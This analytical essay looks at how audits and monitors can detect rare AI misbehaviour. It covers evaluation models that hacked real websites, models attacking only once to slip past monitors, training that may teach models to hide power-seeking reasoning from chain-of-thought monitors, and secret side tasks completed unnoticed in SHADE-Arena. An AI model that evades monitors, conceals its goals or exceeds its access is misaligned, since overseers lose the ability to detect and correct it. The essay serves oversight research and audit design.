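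In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, including three incidents of hacking real websites, and that Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review. An audit of a random 1% of those occasions would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the three incidents. Comparing flag rates would not have helped, because a rate of 3 in 141,006 is too low to produce a detectable gap.

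Testing in advance does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of any incident during the next million episodes. The incident rate then has to be below about 5 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 60 million test episodes without an incident, and a monitor that would have caught any that occurred. At these risk and confidence levels, the test has to be about 60 times as large as the deployment, however long the deployment is.

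Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it contains the misbehaviour. This gives the developer more information than a single answer, which shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, even when the probability is as low as one in a million. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

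In their method, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could therefore forecast that the worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000 would produce the misbehaviour about 1.7% of the time.

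Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900 in tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. An error of a factor of ten is large, but the alternative is usually a clean test that provides no forecast. The method fits a line to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual prompts can change the result, and it assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Most of the experiments also calculated the probability of one specific harmful text. An auditor would find it much harder to calculate the probability of misbehavior in a long episode, where a model could misbehave in many ways.

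Anthropic offers a more hopeful argument, that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once and so give its monitors another chance. It considers a model that attacks at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack. Given many opportunities, such a model has about a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice. But that 63% combines a 37% chance of no attack with a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of exactly one attack is also 37%, so among the models that attack at all, 58% do so only once. Anthropic adds that a real model is unlikely to hit this rate exactly, which makes a single attack less likely. If even one attack is unacceptable, however, the developer needs a monitor that can block it, because catching a second would be too late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures does not establish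 reliability across settings.

### The accidental grading of chains of thought

The harm during training is different because each episode in which the model gets a better reward by hiding something makes it slightly more likely to hide it again. A developer therefore needs to know how much of this reinforcement a model can receive before its reasoning becomes misleading, and whether an audit would detect the problem in time.

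OpenAI faced this problem when graders accidentally saw its models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's review cites the models' monitorability scores, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, as well as the lack of an easily measured effect on the graders' rewards. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

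According to the review, this evidence rules out a huge and easily measurable effect, which had been plausible beforehand. The monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, can register a large change. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra. The drop doesn't show what caused it, but a steady score is more reassuring because we know the score can fall.

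Redwood is concerned about effects too small for these measurements to detect, as in the two earlier scenarios. In one, the faulty grader marks down only the 0.1% of its episodes in which the model mentions power-seeking goals. In the other, the reasoning slightly shifts the grader's score in 1% of the episodes it grades.

The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If it punished 0.1% of those for mentioning power-seeking goals, the affected share of all episodes would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The review misprints this as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which fits the scenario where the grader's score shifted in 1% of the episodes it scored. In a run of 100 million episodes, the grader would have scored 1.5 million, and either punished 1,500 for mentioning power-seeking goals or shifted its score in 15,000.

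The slip matters because the review later argues from the larger figure. It says that OpenAI may do so much reinforcement learning that 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it is still more than the amount used in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, that fraction would be 1.5 billion tokens. The correct figure for the power-seeking scenario, which Redwood finds more worrying, is 150 million. The argument still holds in outline, but the tenfold smaller figure weakens it for that scenario.

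### Why a tiny effect can add up

The argument assumes that training pressure accumulates in proportion to its size. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, measured in standard deviations, then training on N episodes changes the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 episodes in which it accounts for all the variation. Redwood expects this from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small updates and knows of no strong evidence against it, but says the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

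If this is right, larger training runs make the audit harder. The total pressure is the effect size multiplied by the number of training episodes, but the smallest effect an auditor can detect shrinks only with the square root of the number of audit episodes. When a training run grows tenfold, the auditor therefore needs 100 times as many audit episodes to keep the same limit on the total pressure that could go undetected.

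OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately exposed reasoning to a grader. The review reports that all but one of them had more affected samples than any released model, and that the measured properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds, did not change. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, but training may change others at different speeds, so Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated with a property closer to rare mentions of misaligned goals.

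Reading a random sample of affected episodes could also test the power-seeking scenario. If 0.1% of them mentioned such goals, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. The sample would have to come from early in training, before the model had learned not to mention these goals. Redwood acknowledges that OpenAI's staff, or models searching for anomalies, may already have read enough episodes to notice.

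### A limit that more episodes cannot lower

OpenAI's evidence about the graders has a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. According to the review, a grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood thinks it plausible that such prompt differences cause disagreement on 3% of episodes. If so, the comparison would be too coarse to rule out that access to the reasoning causes disagreement on a further 1%.

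Sampling error alone does not justify that conclusion. To distinguish 3% disagreement from 4%, an auditor needs about 4,200 episodes in each arm, which is few for a company that trains on millions. Distinguishing 3% from 3.1% takes about 366,000 per arm, which is expensive but possible.

The prompts are the real difficulty. One pair of prompts might produce 2.5% disagreement and another 3.5%, however many episodes the graders score. If the disagreement varies between pairs with a standard deviation σ, and the auditor uses k independent pairs and n episodes in each arm, then

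Minimum detectable difference = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2σ²/k + V/n)

V is the variance that the episodes contribute, calculated as for two separate batches. More episodes shrink only the second term. The next table gives the minimum detectable difference in percentage points, assuming an invented σ of 0.5 points.

| Prompt pairs in each arm | 4,200 episodes per arm | 366,000 episodes per arm | Unlimited episodes |
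|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| No variation between prompts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

With one pair of prompts in each arm, the auditor could never detect the 1-point effect Redwood worries about. So if prompts matter this much, Redwood is right about the measurement, but the reason is the small number of prompts, not the 3%. OpenAI could settle the matter by reporting how much the disagreement varies across many prompts.

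A better design keeps the prompt fixed, so that its peculiarities largely cancel out. In its article on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research suggests taking random episodes, altering only the chain of thought, and checking whether the reward changes. If a grader always gives the same score to the same input, a single changed reward proves that it has access to the reasoning. Testing 300 episodes then gives a 95% chance of detecting a grader whose score changes in 1% of cases. If the grader's scores for the same input vary at random, the auditor may again need thousands of episodes, but this kind of noise does shrink as the sample grows.

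Random alterations could still miss a grader that reacts only to admissions of misaligned goals. The auditor can write such admissions into a few hundred chains of thought and compare the rewards with and without them. The auditor then doesn't have to rely on the model to produce them, which it does in only one episode in a thousand.

The size of the change in score matters as well as its frequency. Redwood's calculation conservatively treats every disagreement as a swing from the highest score to the lowest. Redwood would prefer to know the difference in reward between graders with and without access to the reasoning, averaged over several prompts and divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. That ratio would measure how much of the training signal came from the reasoning.

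### How worried to be

Redwood judges that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the concern it would otherwise have about deploying the affected models. It estimates about a 3% chance that the accident taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying thoughts. Even if it did, Redwood expects the models' reasoning to reveal most attempts at damaging actions. The main loss would be evidence of any bad goals the models had, and later models trained on their outputs might learn the same suppression.

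This judgement depends partly on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the company had reported selectively, because it makes several claims without sharing the supporting data. The size of the training run, which determines how much a small effect could matter, is commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's accident exposed a larger share of episodes, about 8% for Mythos Preview. The error was confined to graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. In April 2026, Anthropic did not know how much the error had affected the model's reasoning, but thought it had plausibly improved the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a secret side task, the share of long chains of thought in which the model succeeded unnoticed had risen from about 0% to 3.8%.

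Anthropic later estimated, in an August report quoted by thezvi, that reasoning was exposed in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thezvi reports that Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. The rise in the SHADE-Arena score is limited evidence for this, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessor. A control run without the error would be more convincing.

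Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. According to the investor site Webull, new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes. If a random sample of 3,000 reward inputs contained no exposed reasoning, it would support that claim with 95% confidence. If an error affects every episode in an environment, inspecting one input from each environment would find it with less work, however rarely that environment appears in training.

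### Gap size, base rate and audit share

The running example fixes the gap and the flag rates. To see how incidents change with them, suppose instead that before training, A alone catches 20% of bad episodes, B alone catches another 20%, and both catch the remaining 60%. Neither flags any good episodes. Training then teaches the model to hide from A some of the misbehaviour that both used to catch, but B still catches it. The gap is the share of all episodes in which this happens, and the auditor knows that it started at zero.

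The number of incidents before a likely alarm depends on the size of the gap relative to the base rate. When the gap is half the base rate, A misses about 16 incidents before a likely alarm under total auditing, whether misbehaviour occurs in 2% of episodes or in 0.02%. With a fixed gap of 0.1 percentage points, about 18 times as many incidents occur before a likely alarm at a base rate of 2% as at 0.2%, because the monitors' ordinary disagreements obscure the gap at the higher rate.

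The table leaves out systematic error. If a small change in B's instructions would shift the gap by 0.05 points, a measured gap of 0.01 points can't be trusted, however many episodes the audit includes.

| Gap (points) | Base rate | Episodes run, all audited | Incidents A misses, all audited | Episodes run, 1% audited | Incidents A misses, 1% audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 1,100 | 16 | 111,000 | 1,600 |
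| 0.5 | 2% | 3,200 | 29 | 320,000 | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 56,000 | 280 | 5.6 million | 28,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 11,000 | 16 | 1.1 million | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 560,000 | 280 | 56 million | 28,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 111,000 | 16 | 11 million | 1,600 |
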